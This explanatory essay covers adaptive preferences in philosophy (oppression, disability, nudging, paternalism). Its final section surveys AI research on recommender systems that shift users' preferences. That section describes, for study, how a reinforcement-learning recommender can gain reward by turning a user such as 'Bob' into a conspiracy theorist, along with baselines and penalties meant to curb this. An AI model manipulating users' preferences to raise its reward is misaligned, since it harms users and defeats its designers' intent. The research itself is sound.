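1. Whether a society is oppressive depends partly on whether its people get what they prefer, leaving aside preferences that have adapted in the bad way.
2. According to Enoch, whether preferences have adapted in the bad way depends partly on whether the society is oppressive.
3. Some societies could give people exactly the preferences that they go on to satisfy.
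4. In such a society, there may be no fact about whether it is oppressive or whether the preferences are suspect, because each depends on the other.

Suppose a society offers women only roles that involve caring for others, and men only roles that reward pursuing their own interests. The women become somewhat altruistic and the men somewhat self-centred, though neither to an unreasonable degree, and everyone likes the role they get. We could say that the women's preferences are sound, so the society seems to serve them well, or that the society is oppressive, so their preferences are suspect. Pettigrew worries that we have no grounds for choosing between these descriptions.

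The circle depends on the first premise. If closing careers to women is unjust whether or not they want those careers, Enoch can call the society unjust and then ask whether the injustice shaped what the women want. He already rules out defining the injustice as the damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain. In Meera's case, he can say that she is entitled to enough food, whatever she thinks about it. But someone who measures justice entirely by how far people get what they prefer can't give this reply, and that person most needs a test for suspect preferences.

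Social contract theory offers a standard of injustice that doesn't depend on people's actual preferences. In John Rawls's version, people choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Applied to adaptive preferences, the theory yields a two-part test of how a preference came about and whether the person can justify keeping it. People who didn't know whether they would be husbands or wives would surely reject a custom that leaves wives malnourished, so Meera's preference fails the first part if that custom produced it. She can apply the second part herself by considering whether she could defend going hungry to people who regarded one another as equals.

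The imaginary agreement is only as good as the description of the people who make it. Feminist philosophers have typically criticized Rawls for picturing people apart from their actual relationships. Meera might say that anyone who forgets what it is to be a wife and mother is in no position to judge her. Her objection wouldn't justify the custom, since a stranger can see that she is starving, but it is stronger in milder cases, such as that of a daughter who turns down a job abroad to look after her parents. The agreement also doesn't show what caused a particular woman's preference, because a custom can be unjust without having shaped what she wants.

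### Disability as a hard case

Meera's case is fairly easy because almost everyone agrees that malnutrition is bad. Disability is harder because many people assume that a serious disability makes life worse, and many disabled people disagree.

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said that their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger call this a paradox because most outside observers think such people lead an undesirable life. Whether they rated their lives well or badly, the people interviewed gave similar explanations, saying that their quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on their relationships with other people.

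Other studies have had similar findings. In research listed by the Independent Living Institute, three-quarters of people with spinal cord injuries rated their quality of life as good or excellent, and the extent of their paralysis made no difference. Fewer than a third of quadriplegic people who used ventilators were dissatisfied with their lives. Hospital staff consistently overestimated how depressed their patients with spinal cord injuries were.

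One explanation for these answers is that disabled people have adapted, and writers usually offer it as a reason to set the answers aside. According to *Hedonic Damages and Disability*, the theory of adaptive preferences doesn't require disregarding such preferences in every case, but writers have nearly always used the concept to argue for disregarding what people say, choose or feel.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes attacked this use of the concept in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). Her argument, aimed partly at Nussbaum, runs roughly as follows:

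1. Everybody adapts to circumstances, and we usually trust people's preferences anyway. Nobody doubts a contented accountant because he once hoped to play professional basketball.
2. Anyone who distrusts contented disabled people therefore needs a further reason, namely that they have adapted to something bad.
3. But whether disability is bad for people is the very question on which they are giving evidence.
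4. Calling their contentment adaptive in the sense that discredits it therefore assumes the answer.

Barnes adds that the same reasoning would discredit too many other people. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, gives the example of someone telling a gay man that he only thinks he is happy being gay because his preferences have adapted. Many people in the 1950s would have found that remark sensible. They would have relied on their own view of gay life and treated the man's evidence against it as a symptom of his adapted preferences.

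Her argument shows that calling a preference "adaptive" is no substitute for evidence that disability is bad, but it leaves open whether such evidence exists. Marsh distinguishes several claims a disabled person might make. A woman who has been deaf from birth knows better than anyone whether she likes her life and values being deaf. She is less well placed to say that she would have been no happier if she could hear, because she has never heard anything. She is even less well placed to say whether deaf people in general are as well off as others. Hearing people have the same problem when they say that deafness would have made them less happy.

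Disabled people also disagree among themselves. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, whose disorder makes her bones break easily, as saying that whatever good has come of it, "the disorder itself is not good." He cites a study in which 58 per cent of people with locked-in syndrome, a condition of almost total paralysis, did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. This doesn't prove they were unhappy, since someone can be fairly content and still not want aggressive treatment. But other studies he cites found that disabilities acquired later in life often permanently reduce people's well-being, even after they have adapted. In Albrecht and Devlieger's study, over 45 per cent of people with moderate to serious disabilities did not rate their quality of life as good or excellent.

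Rating one's life highly is also different from preferring to be disabled. People with a permanent colostomy, for example, may be content with their lives but still want to be rid of the colostomy, in which case there is no adaptive preference to explain.

In a companion article, Barnes (2009) says she thinks a disability can be a harm in a restricted sense without making a person's life less good overall. She denies that her view implies that causing disability is harmless, or that people may disable others or withhold treatment.

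Khader's test can't settle the dispute, because we can't apply it until we know whether a disabled person is flourishing. Enoch's test does somewhat better because it considers how society has treated disabled people, and that treatment can make them want a cure as well as make them content. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) imagines a patient who agrees to risky surgery because films, schools and parents have all taught that only productive lives have value. Without the surgery, the patient may become too ill to do the only kind of work they regard as productive. The post suggests that such consent may not be fully effective. If so, a disabled person's wish to be cured can be as suspect as another's wish to stay as she is.

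It also helps to separate people's views of a disability from their views of how others treat them. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair has lost interest in the town library because it has steps and no ramp. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon (2020) argues that all adaptive preferences lack autonomy but only some are irrational. The man may be sensible to spend his afternoons elsewhere. The council still can't cite his lack of interest as a reason not to build a ramp, and we can see why without thinking that using a wheelchair is bad.

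### Is adaptation the problem at all?

All of these tests look for something besides adaptation, such as malnutrition, a lack of options or a violation of rights. This suits Dorsey's claim in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that adaptation can't be what is wrong in the troubling cases. Changing one feature of a case at a time makes the conclusion plausible:

1. If adaptation were what is wrong, then removing it from a troubling case should remove the trouble.
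2. Suppose Meera had always had good alternatives, and a preacher convinced her that wives should go hungry. Her preference would no longer be an adaptation to her options, but it would be just as troubling.
3. Adding adaptation to a harmless case should likewise make it troubling.
4. The would-be basketball player adapted to his lack of talent and became an accountant, and nobody is troubled.
5. Whatever is wrong with Meera's preference must therefore be something else, such as the harm it does her or the injustice behind it.

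Enoch does think that adaptation itself is often irrational in one respect, even when it is wise overall. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to want that belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, when the fox stops wanting the grapes because wanting them hurts, he has a reason to be rid of the desire but has learned nothing about the grapes. But the would-be composer's change of heart has the same fault, so the fault can't explain why Meera's case is so much worse. Enoch also doesn't think it makes a preference any less the person's own.

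A better answer to Dorsey is that adaptation can make a preference poor evidence of what is good for someone. We normally treat people's preferences as evidence about their options. If most people who have tried two villages prefer the one with the school, that is a reason to think the school is good for them. But suppose the goat-herding girl would have come to prefer whichever life she was given. Then her preference for goats gives us little reason to think that herding goats is better for her than school. This would be true even if she were healthy and well informed and nobody had wronged her.

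Elster made a related complaint about the fox, whose preference came from the allocation it was supposed to justify. The preacher's teaching would also make Meera's preference poor evidence, so adaptation isn't the only possible cause. But it is the one to look for when the people who control someone's options appeal to what she wants.

The answer is consistent with much of Dorsey's view, since it doesn't imply that adaptation makes a preference harmful or alien to the person who has it. Setting aside a piece of evidence also doesn't give us evidence for the opposite conclusion. If a deaf woman's contentment counts for little because she would have been content either way, that doesn't show that she is worse off than hearing people. Hearing people have also adapted to their lives, so we should equally discount their belief that they are better off.

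## What may others do about a preference they judge to be adaptive?

Others may usually offer the person better options and argue with her, but they seldom have good grounds for overruling her. Even if her circumstances explain what she wants, she may have built a life around it.

Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the standpoint of one time in her life and good for her from the standpoint of another. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change what a person values. At twelve, the girl in the village without a school would probably have been better off going to school and becoming someone who valued it. At forty, she owns sixty goats and is teaching her nephews to herd. If an official sold the herd and enrolled her in a class, he would take away what she cares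 about most and give her something she doesn't want. Terlazzo thinks such cases are possible on all the most widely defended theories of well-being.

Others can therefore reasonably regret that she came to prefer keeping goats and still help her do it. Their regret is a reason to build a school for her nieces, but a much weaker reason to interfere with her. The argument is less convincing for Meera, who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat, because she stays malnourished no matter how long she has believed that wives should eat less.

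### Being glad afterwards

Someone who wants to change another person's preferences may predict that the person will thank them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use a version of this prediction to test whether a nudge is acceptable. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open, as when a cafeteria lists the healthy dishes first. By their test, this nudge is acceptable if the customers would judge themselves better off as a result.

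Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains that the test is hypothetical. We imagine asking the person afterwards, when she has had time to reflect, has all the relevant evidence and is thinking rationally. We should also ask whether she is glad someone nudged her, since she may like the result and still resent the interference.

The test works well for a customer who already wants to be healthy, but less well when the nudge changes what people want. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, acknowledges that people might be content with either of two nudges. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose default health plan is cheap and covers little. She prefers it, but she might have been just as happy with a more expensive plan if that had been the default.

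In 2019 Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul raised the same worry about life-changing experiences. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test gives no unique answer in these cases, because people might be happy with whichever choice they made. They suggest that looking directly at welfare may settle the matter, though there are serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

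Suppose a charity wants to help contented wives in a town where husbands control the money. Kavita, one of these wives, would never choose to attend a discussion about marriage, because she thinks complaining breaks up families. But the charity also runs the clinic, and it holds the discussions in the waiting room before her baby's check-ups. After six months she resents her position. She quarrels with her husband and sleeps badly, but she says she is glad of the discussions and would not want her old outlook back.

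The charity acted well by the test of later approval, but if it had stayed away, Kavita would have been glad of that too. A preacher who turned angry wives into contented ones could also earn their sincere thanks, so his work would pass the test as well.

### Asking before and after

An obvious fix is to require the person's agreement beforehand as well. The charity would then fail the test, because Kavita would have refused. This requirement stops others from justifying an intervention by approval that the intervention itself produced, but it also means that the suspect preference may lead the person to block attempts to change it.

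The veto is weaker if we imagine asking a well-informed Kavita. In Nussbaum's example, Vasanti already thought her husband's abuse was bad, so she might well have agreed in advance to be helped if someone had told her about her rights and offered her somewhere safe to live. But Kavita sees nothing wrong with her husband controlling the money, so information alone may not persuade her.

Pettigrew has a different objection to the repair. He describes someone who rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120, but who will rate them at 12 and 8 if he adopts a child. This person prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, but adopting leaves him with a life he rates at 12 when he could have had one he rated at 120.

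Pettigrew therefore replaces the person's ratings at a given moment with what he calls global utilities. These are weighted averages of the ratings that her past, present and future selves give to a life. If the would-be parent gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, becoming a parent scores

¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99.

Remaining childless scores 120 because his ratings don't change in that life. A nudge towards adoption fails the test, which requires global utilities to favour it both before and after the nudge happens.

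Kavita's ratings might look like this:

| When Kavita gives the ratings | Life without the discussions | Life with the discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discussions | 12 | 8 |
| Later, if she attends | 4 | 10 |
| Later, if she never attends | 12 | 8 |

With the same weights, life with the discussions scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 10 = 8.5, and life without them scores 12. No other weights would reverse this, because she never rates the new life above 10. The programme fails the test even though she will later prefer her new life by 10 to 4. The test counts her earlier contentment at full value, which is what Sen warned against. It also assumes that her 12 and her 10 are on the same scale.

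If Kavita became a passionate campaigner and rated her new life at 28, its score beforehand would rise to 13 and the programme would pass. So manufactured approval can still justify an intervention if it is strong enough. In Pettigrew's own example, a man prefers childlessness by 12 to 8, and Pettigrew says it seems wrong for a government to nudge him to adopt. But the man would rate parenthood at 128 once he was a father, so the nudge passes Pettigrew's test if his future self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight.

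Pettigrew's other requirements for nudging are strict. The person nudged should choose the weights, and if she hasn't chosen any, the government needs strong evidence of how she would choose them, which he admits is hard to get. He argues that a government abuses its power when it shapes people's aims in ways they would not have chosen, much as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. Everyone's aims come partly from outside, so his objection is to influence from someone with great power over the person. A charity that runs the only clinic in town should worry about this more than a group of Kavita's neighbours should.

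### Comparing both futures

A parent who makes a child practise the piano may say, "You'll be glad I did it." In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) argues that this prediction by itself never justifies a decision. She extends Harman's (2009) *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, which is about the reasons people give themselves, as when someone stays in to finish a paper because they will be glad of it tomorrow.

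Howard's most vivid example is an old French circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown was grateful. Howard argues that the father should have considered both futures:

1. If he breaks his son's legs, his son will be glad.
2. But the boy will have fewer lives open to him, so his gladness may only be a way of coping.
3. If the father leaves his son's legs alone, his son will be glad of that, and reasonably so.
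4. The son's future attitudes can therefore justify leaving his legs alone, but they cannot justify breaking them.

The father can accept this argument even if he thinks clowning is the best job in the world. Unlike Pettigrew, Howard does not compare how pleased the son would be in each future, because each future would give the son different values.

Howard's method does not always produce an answer. She considers a hearing mother deciding whether her deaf baby should have cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the auditory nerve. The child could reasonably be glad of either decision. Howard thinks the mother may also reasonably deny that deafness significantly narrows his options, so she has no special reason to distrust his gladness if he grows up without implants. The mother therefore has to decide on other grounds.

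Kavita would be glad with or without the discussions. Howard's method favours the charity if her present contentment may be an adaptation and her later approval would be reasonable. Howard's discussion of a case from Rawls can help us judge whether it would be. In that case, a psychiatrist gives a patient shock treatment that changes her philosophical beliefs. If the treatment merely implants her gratitude, that gratitude does not justify the treatment. It may help justify it if she develops values that she can defend without mentioning the treatment. Similarly, Kavita's approval is a better justification for the discussions if she can explain what is unfair about her marriage than if she repeats what the organisers told her.

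But this result depends on the judgement that Kavita has adapted. If she is content because her marriage suits her, both futures would leave her reasonably glad, and comparing them would not favour either. Howard also writes about parents so that she can set aside the question of who has authority to decide for others, but a charity has no such authority over Kavita.

### Paternalism and bargaining

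The paternalism objection is that Kavita is an adult who knows her marriage better than the charity does, and that her life is hers to run even if she is wrong about it. Calling her preference adaptive increases the risk of paternalism, because the organisers can then dismiss her disagreement as a symptom while still counting any agreement as insight. An essay in The Philosopher describes how familiar stories about women in the global South encourage this response. Readers learn that poverty and culture limit these women's options, and begin to wonder whether the women make choices at all.

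In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) writes that outsiders tend to imagine women who follow patriarchal customs in one of two ways. The "prisoner of patriarchy" obeys only because others force her to, and the "dupe of patriarchy" accepts every norm of her culture. The veiled Pirzadi women she describes fit neither picture. They complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains, and joke that they look like water buffaloes. They call themselves "frogs in a well" because seclusion has kept them ignorant of much that goes on around them.

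They also have reasons to wear it. Many consider it part of who they are, and they have a stake in their reputation and their elders' approval. A woman in a hurry can go out with it over the old clothes she wore for housework. Some tell their husbands they are going to the bazaar and go to the cinema instead, knowing their husbands wouldn't recognize them in the street.

Narayan concludes that these women choose a bundle of things they want and things they don't, without the power to choose only some of them. She calls this bargaining with patriarchy. Kandiyoti, in *Bargaining with Patriarchy*, similarly studies the strategies women use within the constraints of their society. On this view, a woman who complies may know exactly what she is giving up. An outsider who wants to help her could try to make the parts of the bundle available separately, for instance by opening a college where women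 can study without giving up seclusion.

Still, a woman can bargain shrewdly over some things and never think to question others. For example, a woman who slips off to the cinema may never have imagined earning her own money. Narayan's examples show that we can't safely infer adaptive preferences from compliance, but they don't rule out that the women have such preferences.

Narayan thinks the state should respect the choice of any adult who has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and is not under outright coercion, even if that person faces strong social pressure and has only one morally acceptable option. To show what a ban on veiling would involve, she imagines police chasing women who wear make-up, holding them and scrubbing their faces. Narayan supports measures that improve women's access to education and jobs and protect their rights.

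### Widening options and talking

The charity can add an option without first deciding whether Kavita has adapted. If she has, a job or a bank account of her own may revive wants she had given up, and if she hasn't, she can ignore it. Terlazzo's earlier argument for judging people's options rather than their choices supports this approach, since the charity can say that wives in the town need more opportunities without criticizing how Kavita lives. New opportunities can also change what people hope for without anyone lecturing them, as happened in West Bengal when women became council leaders.

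But new options can bring new pressures. Once the town has a factory that hires women, Kavita's husband may insist that she work there and still do all the housework. And the people who have adapted most may not realize that an opportunity is meant for them, so someone may have to talk to them about it.

Serene Khader proposes that others respond to a preference they suspect is adaptive by deliberating with the person who holds it. She calls her approach deliberative perfectionism, because it combines discussion with the view that public institutions may promote a conception of the good life. A health worker who suspects that Meera's preference for eating less is adaptive would begin by asking her why she eats less. Meera may not know that she is anaemic, she may fear her mother-in-law, or she may sincerely believe that eating less is her duty. A blood test would help in the first case but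 not in the second. Because Khader thinks an adaptive preference can be autonomous, the health worker's suspicion does not entitle her to overrule Meera.

Deliberation can itself be a way of changing people, as the discussions in the waiting room were. The health worker also has more power than Meera, who may agree with her out of politeness. It helps if Meera knows the purpose of the conversation beforehand and can leave without losing her medical care.

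### If the judgement is wrong

Others can wrongly decide that a woman has adapted, and they can also overlook that she has. The costs of each approach depend on which is true:

| What others do | Cost if she has not adapted | Cost if she has adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Ban what she prefers | She loses something she values and may face the police | She may lose the life she has built and get nothing better |
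| Teach her to resent her position | She may give up a bargain that served her well | She may lose her contentment before she has anywhere to go |
| Add an option | Others waste money, and her family may press her to use it | She may never use it |
| Deliberate with her | She loses time and may feel insulted | She may defend her position and stay deprived |
| Leave her alone | None | Her deprivation continues |

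Others who are unsure should begin by adding options and asking Kavita what she thinks, because it is easier to close an unused evening class than to restore a marriage. The charity should make sure that she could earn a living or find somewhere to stay before it encourages her to confront her husband.

The case for coercion is stronger when acting on the preference harms someone else. If Meera also gives her small daughter too little to eat, the authorities may step in to feed the child, and they don't need to know whether Meera's own preference is adaptive.

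## How do AI researchers define the preference change that would have happened anyway?

The charity could have left Kavita alone by holding no discussions. It is less clear what it would mean for an AI system to leave alone someone who uses it every day. Researchers usually imagine replacing the system with something they consider neutral, such as random content or a system that does nothing, and work out how the person's preferences would then develop. This course of development is the system-free baseline, and any departure from it is the induced preference change. Researchers disagree about what the replacement should be, and different replacements can give different results.

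### Why researchers need a baseline

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show a user, and its designers usually reward it for engagement, such as clicks. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that this measure does not account for changes in preferences. A system that replaced all of a user's interests with new ones would still score well as long as she kept clicking.

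Some preferences are also easier to satisfy than others. There may be far more videos about football than about medieval music, and a passionate fan may click more than someone with mild interests. Designers increasingly train recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. A system trained this way can earn more reward by making its users easier to satisfy, even though nobody designed it to change them.

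In the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories unless he has already become a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy video it shows him, because he rates that video by his original preferences. It gains 100 points for each later one, because by then he has been converted. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as they come in will therefore convert him if it has at least three turns. Optimizing only for the next turn would protect Bob, but it wouldn't protect all users. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users lose trust later, so a system that ignores later turns will keep choosing it.

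Researchers also need a baseline to measure influence in real people. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot every day for about a month. Among those assigned to personal topics, the share who favoured AI as a partner for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent. That rise alone doesn't show that the conversations caused it, since people in general might have been warming to chatbots. But among participants assigned to other topics, the share fell from 20.2 to 19.0 per cent, so the increase relative to this group was 12.8 percentage points. The groups started at different levels, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The second group also used a chatbot daily, so the comparison measures the effect of the conversation topic, not the effect of having a chatbot.

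### Random content as a stand-in

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe an ideal baseline, an omniscient user who has access to all content, can take it all in, and fully controls how her own preferences develop. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they substitute a user who sees randomly chosen content. They call the changes in this user's preferences "natural preference shifts". They claim only that a system whose users change in much the same way is unlikely to do great harm, not that the changes are good. They also use a cruder baseline, the user's initial preferences.

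Showing someone random videos is very different from the ideal of an omniscient user. An omniscient user would know about the one lecture that could change her mind, but someone watching random videos may never come across it. Random content does stop a recommender from steering users by choosing what they see.

To measure how far a recommender moves someone from the baseline, they use the formula

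D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · bₜ].

Here xₜ is the item she picks at step t, uₜ is her preferences at that step, and bₜ is the preferences she would have had on the baseline. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives its value according to those preferences, and E is the average over the ways things might go. Suppose Lena picks a true-crime video that she values at 0.9, but would have valued at only 0.2 if she had been seeing random content. This adds 0.7 to the distance. A cookery video that she would value at 0.6 either way adds nothing. Because the formula includes only what she picks, it can miss interests she has lost, such as a former love of opera if she now never chooses it.

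The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, since nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. Preferences and items were points on a circle, and a user valued an item more the closer it was to her preferences. Users started at around 130 degrees. The researchers made users more predictable near 80 degrees and especially near 270 degrees, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. They compared recommenders trained to maximise immediate engagement with others trained to maximise it over a long horizon. Some of each kind were also penalised during training for moving users away from the two baselines.

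| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-content preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users picked items that had almost no value by their original preferences. With the penalty, it got about 30 per cent less engagement but scored much better on both baselines. The researchers trained the penalised recommenders to maximise the combined score, so the result of 16.05 is less impressive than it looks. Even the penalised long-horizon recommender changed its users' preferences. They would have valued what they picked more with their original preferences (6.21)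 than they did with their new ones (5.28).

The way users change in the simulation is an assumption, adapted from the chosen-preferences model in economics. Each user shifts towards preferences that would make her expected feed more satisfying. She also expects the most common content to become even more common. If her feed is 60 per cent sport and 40 per cent politics, she expects about 77 per cent sport in future. Users therefore come to like what they expect to be offered, which makes their preferences adaptive in the broad sense. Users who see random content follow the same rule, so the baseline includes adaptation too.

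Designers can't observe how a real user's preferences would have developed with a different recommender, so Carroll and colleagues propose training a model on past feeds and choices to predict this. Earlier recommenders have already influenced existing users, so the model first has to estimate what each user liked at the start. In the simulation, the method's estimates ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly, but gave the unpenalised long-horizon one a combined score of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. Designers using the method on real people could check its predictions of users' choices, but not its estimates of users' preferences.

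### Removing the reason to influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to ensure that a system gains nothing by changing people, rather than penalizing it for changing them. In its example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point for going the long way and 10 for going the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push him into the river. If the designers score the agent as though the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, pushing him earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

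For a recommender, the user's preferences take the place of the person on the path. The designers score the system as though her preferences had followed their natural course, which they can set in three ways:

- simulate how her preferences would develop under a default policy they trust, such as random recommendations;
- assume a rule for how preferences usually drift;
- freeze her preferences as they are now.

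In a simulation of a news service, all three methods slowed the change in users' preferences by similar amounts, but none stopped it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a random recommender changed their preferences. If real users are like this, showing them random content still influences them. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to influence people makes a system safe only if its unintended effects on them are harmless.

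### Doing nothing as the baseline

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues replace random content with a system that does nothing. They build on the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system in some state takes an action, receives a reward under a fixed rule and moves to a new state with some probability. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, which represents how she would rate the system's actions in that state of mind. The system's actions can change θ, and so change how she would rate its later actions.

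The model gives precise meanings to three terms:

1. The inaction policy is the policy of always doing nothing.
2. The natural reward evolution is the probability of each possible sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on when the system follows the inaction policy.
3. A policy influences the person if it makes these probabilities different from what they would be under the inaction policy.

Suppose Bob has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist if the system does nothing and a 30 per cent chance if it recommends videos. Under this definition, the recommendations influence him. But if he does become a conspiracy theorist, we can't tell from the definition whether he would have become one anyway. The definition includes any difference in the probabilities, however small, and good influence as well as bad. A tutoring program that gets a pupil interested in algebra influences her in the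 same sense.

### Three ways to use the baseline

The 2024 paper compares eight objectives, or rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. Three of them depend on what would happen under the inaction policy, in which the system does nothing. Of the other five, three use the person's preferences at each moment, at the start or at the end, one covers only the next step, and one relies on a single set of preferences that the designers consider correct.

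The first, natural shifts reward, scores each action by the preferences she would probably have had at that time without the system. This lets her change her mind as she would have anyway, but the system may still influence her. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. Left alone, he won't pursue it. A system that serves the preferences he would have had without it should therefore push him to become a poet. He then dislikes being a poet, but this doesn't count because he would never have felt that way without the system.

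Constrained real-time reward rules this out. The system must serve the preferences the person has at each moment without changing at all how those preferences would naturally evolve. This is so restrictive that in most of the paper's examples, the best policy it allows is to do nothing. The tutoring program would have to avoid making anyone like algebra more.

The third objective, ParetoUD, allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would accept. A policy π is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

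EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the total reward that the person would expect from a policy if she judged it all in cognitive state θ. The system must then choose a policy that meets this condition and is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other such policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

Suppose that Lena could become a true-crime fan, and that her two possible selves would rate a news app's policies like this:

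| Policy | Lena now | Lena as a true-crime fan |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Add a daily news summary | 7 | 6 |
| Add a weekly history programme | 6 | 8 |
| Fill her feed with true crime | 2 | 9 |
| Remove all crime stories | 8 | 3 |

ParetoUD rejects the true-crime feed because Lena's current self would rather the app did nothing. It allows either the news summary or the history programme but doesn't choose between them. It compares ratings only within a column, so unlike Pettigrew's weighted averages, it doesn't require the two selves to use the same scale.

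ParetoUD also rejects removing the crime stories, although the present Lena would like that best. An objection from her true-crime self is enough to rule out a policy, even if Lena never becomes that person, because some policy could make her that person. The more ways a system could change someone, the more possible selves it has to satisfy. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes the test. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

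All three objectives require designers to know what doing nothing would involve. That might mean standing still for a robot, but for a chatbot it could mean never replying, giving a stock answer or not existing, and each might affect a lonely user differently. The paper acknowledges the difficulty but defends the inaction policy as a theoretical tool. It adds that designers should be especially careful about influence when they can't say what inaction would be.

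### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence is unavoidable and often welcome, and that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They would instead let a system influence people up to a limit. They also replace the inaction policy with a reference policy that depends on the setting. For an AI tutor, the right comparison might be a human tutor rather than no teaching.

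At each time t, they measure the distance Δ(t) between the average preferences expected with the system and those expected under the reference policy. They then set two limits:

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

B is a budget for the total gap over the whole period, and δ is a cap on the gap at each step. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 10, would be 4, 4, 5 and 5 over four terms with a human tutor, and 4, 5, 7 and 8 with an AI tutor. The gaps are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If B is 8 and δ is 2.5, the AI tutor stays within the budget but exceeds the cap in the last term.

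The cap is meant to limit how fast preferences change, but the formula limits how far apart the two courses are at any one time, so the gap could jump from nothing to just under the cap in a single step. The formula can also miss influence because it compares averages. If the AI tutor were equally likely to raise the pupil's interest to 9 or lower it to 1, the average would be 5, the same as with the human tutor, and the formula would show no influence. The DR-MDP definition would show influence because it compares whole distributions.

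Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch and leave B, δ, the measure of distance and the reference policy for others to choose. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where a person's existing course reflects harms such as discrimination or addiction.

### How much people change by themselves

All these definitions treat the baseline as something researchers could know, at least in principle. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, show that people's answers can be unsteady over a week or two. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as their number of dependants, years on the waiting list and past drinking. Each session had 60 choices, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The results come from 404 people who completed three to five sessions.

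On average, people changed their answer to the same pair of patients about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. The researchers also inferred from each session how much weight a person gave to each fact. These weights agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, with a correlation of −0.12. AI models trained on the choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the people whose preferences were least stable than for those whose preferences were most stable.

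These people's answers varied between sessions even though nobody was trying to change their minds. If a chatbot had advised them between sessions, a researcher might easily have mistaken this ordinary inconsistency for the chatbot's influence. With a comparison group, a researcher can estimate the chatbot's average effect but can't tell which individuals would have changed their answers anyway.

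Some of the changes may also have been improvements. Many participants came to rely on fewer facts over time, and Keswani and colleagues say that the choices alone can't show whether participants were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. They argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore one caused by fatigue. A baseline that records only how people's answers would have changed includes both kinds of change. The study is also a limited guide to ordinary life, since the patients were imaginary and the participants weren't doctors.

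### Baselines in practice

Researchers who study real platforms have to pick a comparison they can carry out. In their 2024 review of work on social media, Carroll and colleagues list four, of which the first may be the most common:

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| A feed with the newest posts first | The effect of ranking posts in another way |
| Another recommender | The effect of choosing one design over the other |
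| No platform at all | The effect of the whole service, including friends' posts and the time it takes up |
| Random content | The effect of choosing content instead of leaving it to chance |

Suppose Lena's interest in politics, on a scale from 0 to 10, would be 6 with an app's usual feed, 5 with the newest posts first, 4 with random posts and 3 without the app. The usual feed then raises her interest by 1, 2 or 3 points, depending on which alternative it is compared with. All three figures are correct, but a company that wants to play down its influence has a reason to quote the smallest.

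Researchers who study chatbots face the same choice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which researchers adjusted a model to seek a relationship with its users or to avoid one. Comparing the two groups shows how relationship-seeking affects people over 20 daily sessions, but not how they would have felt if they had never talked to the model.

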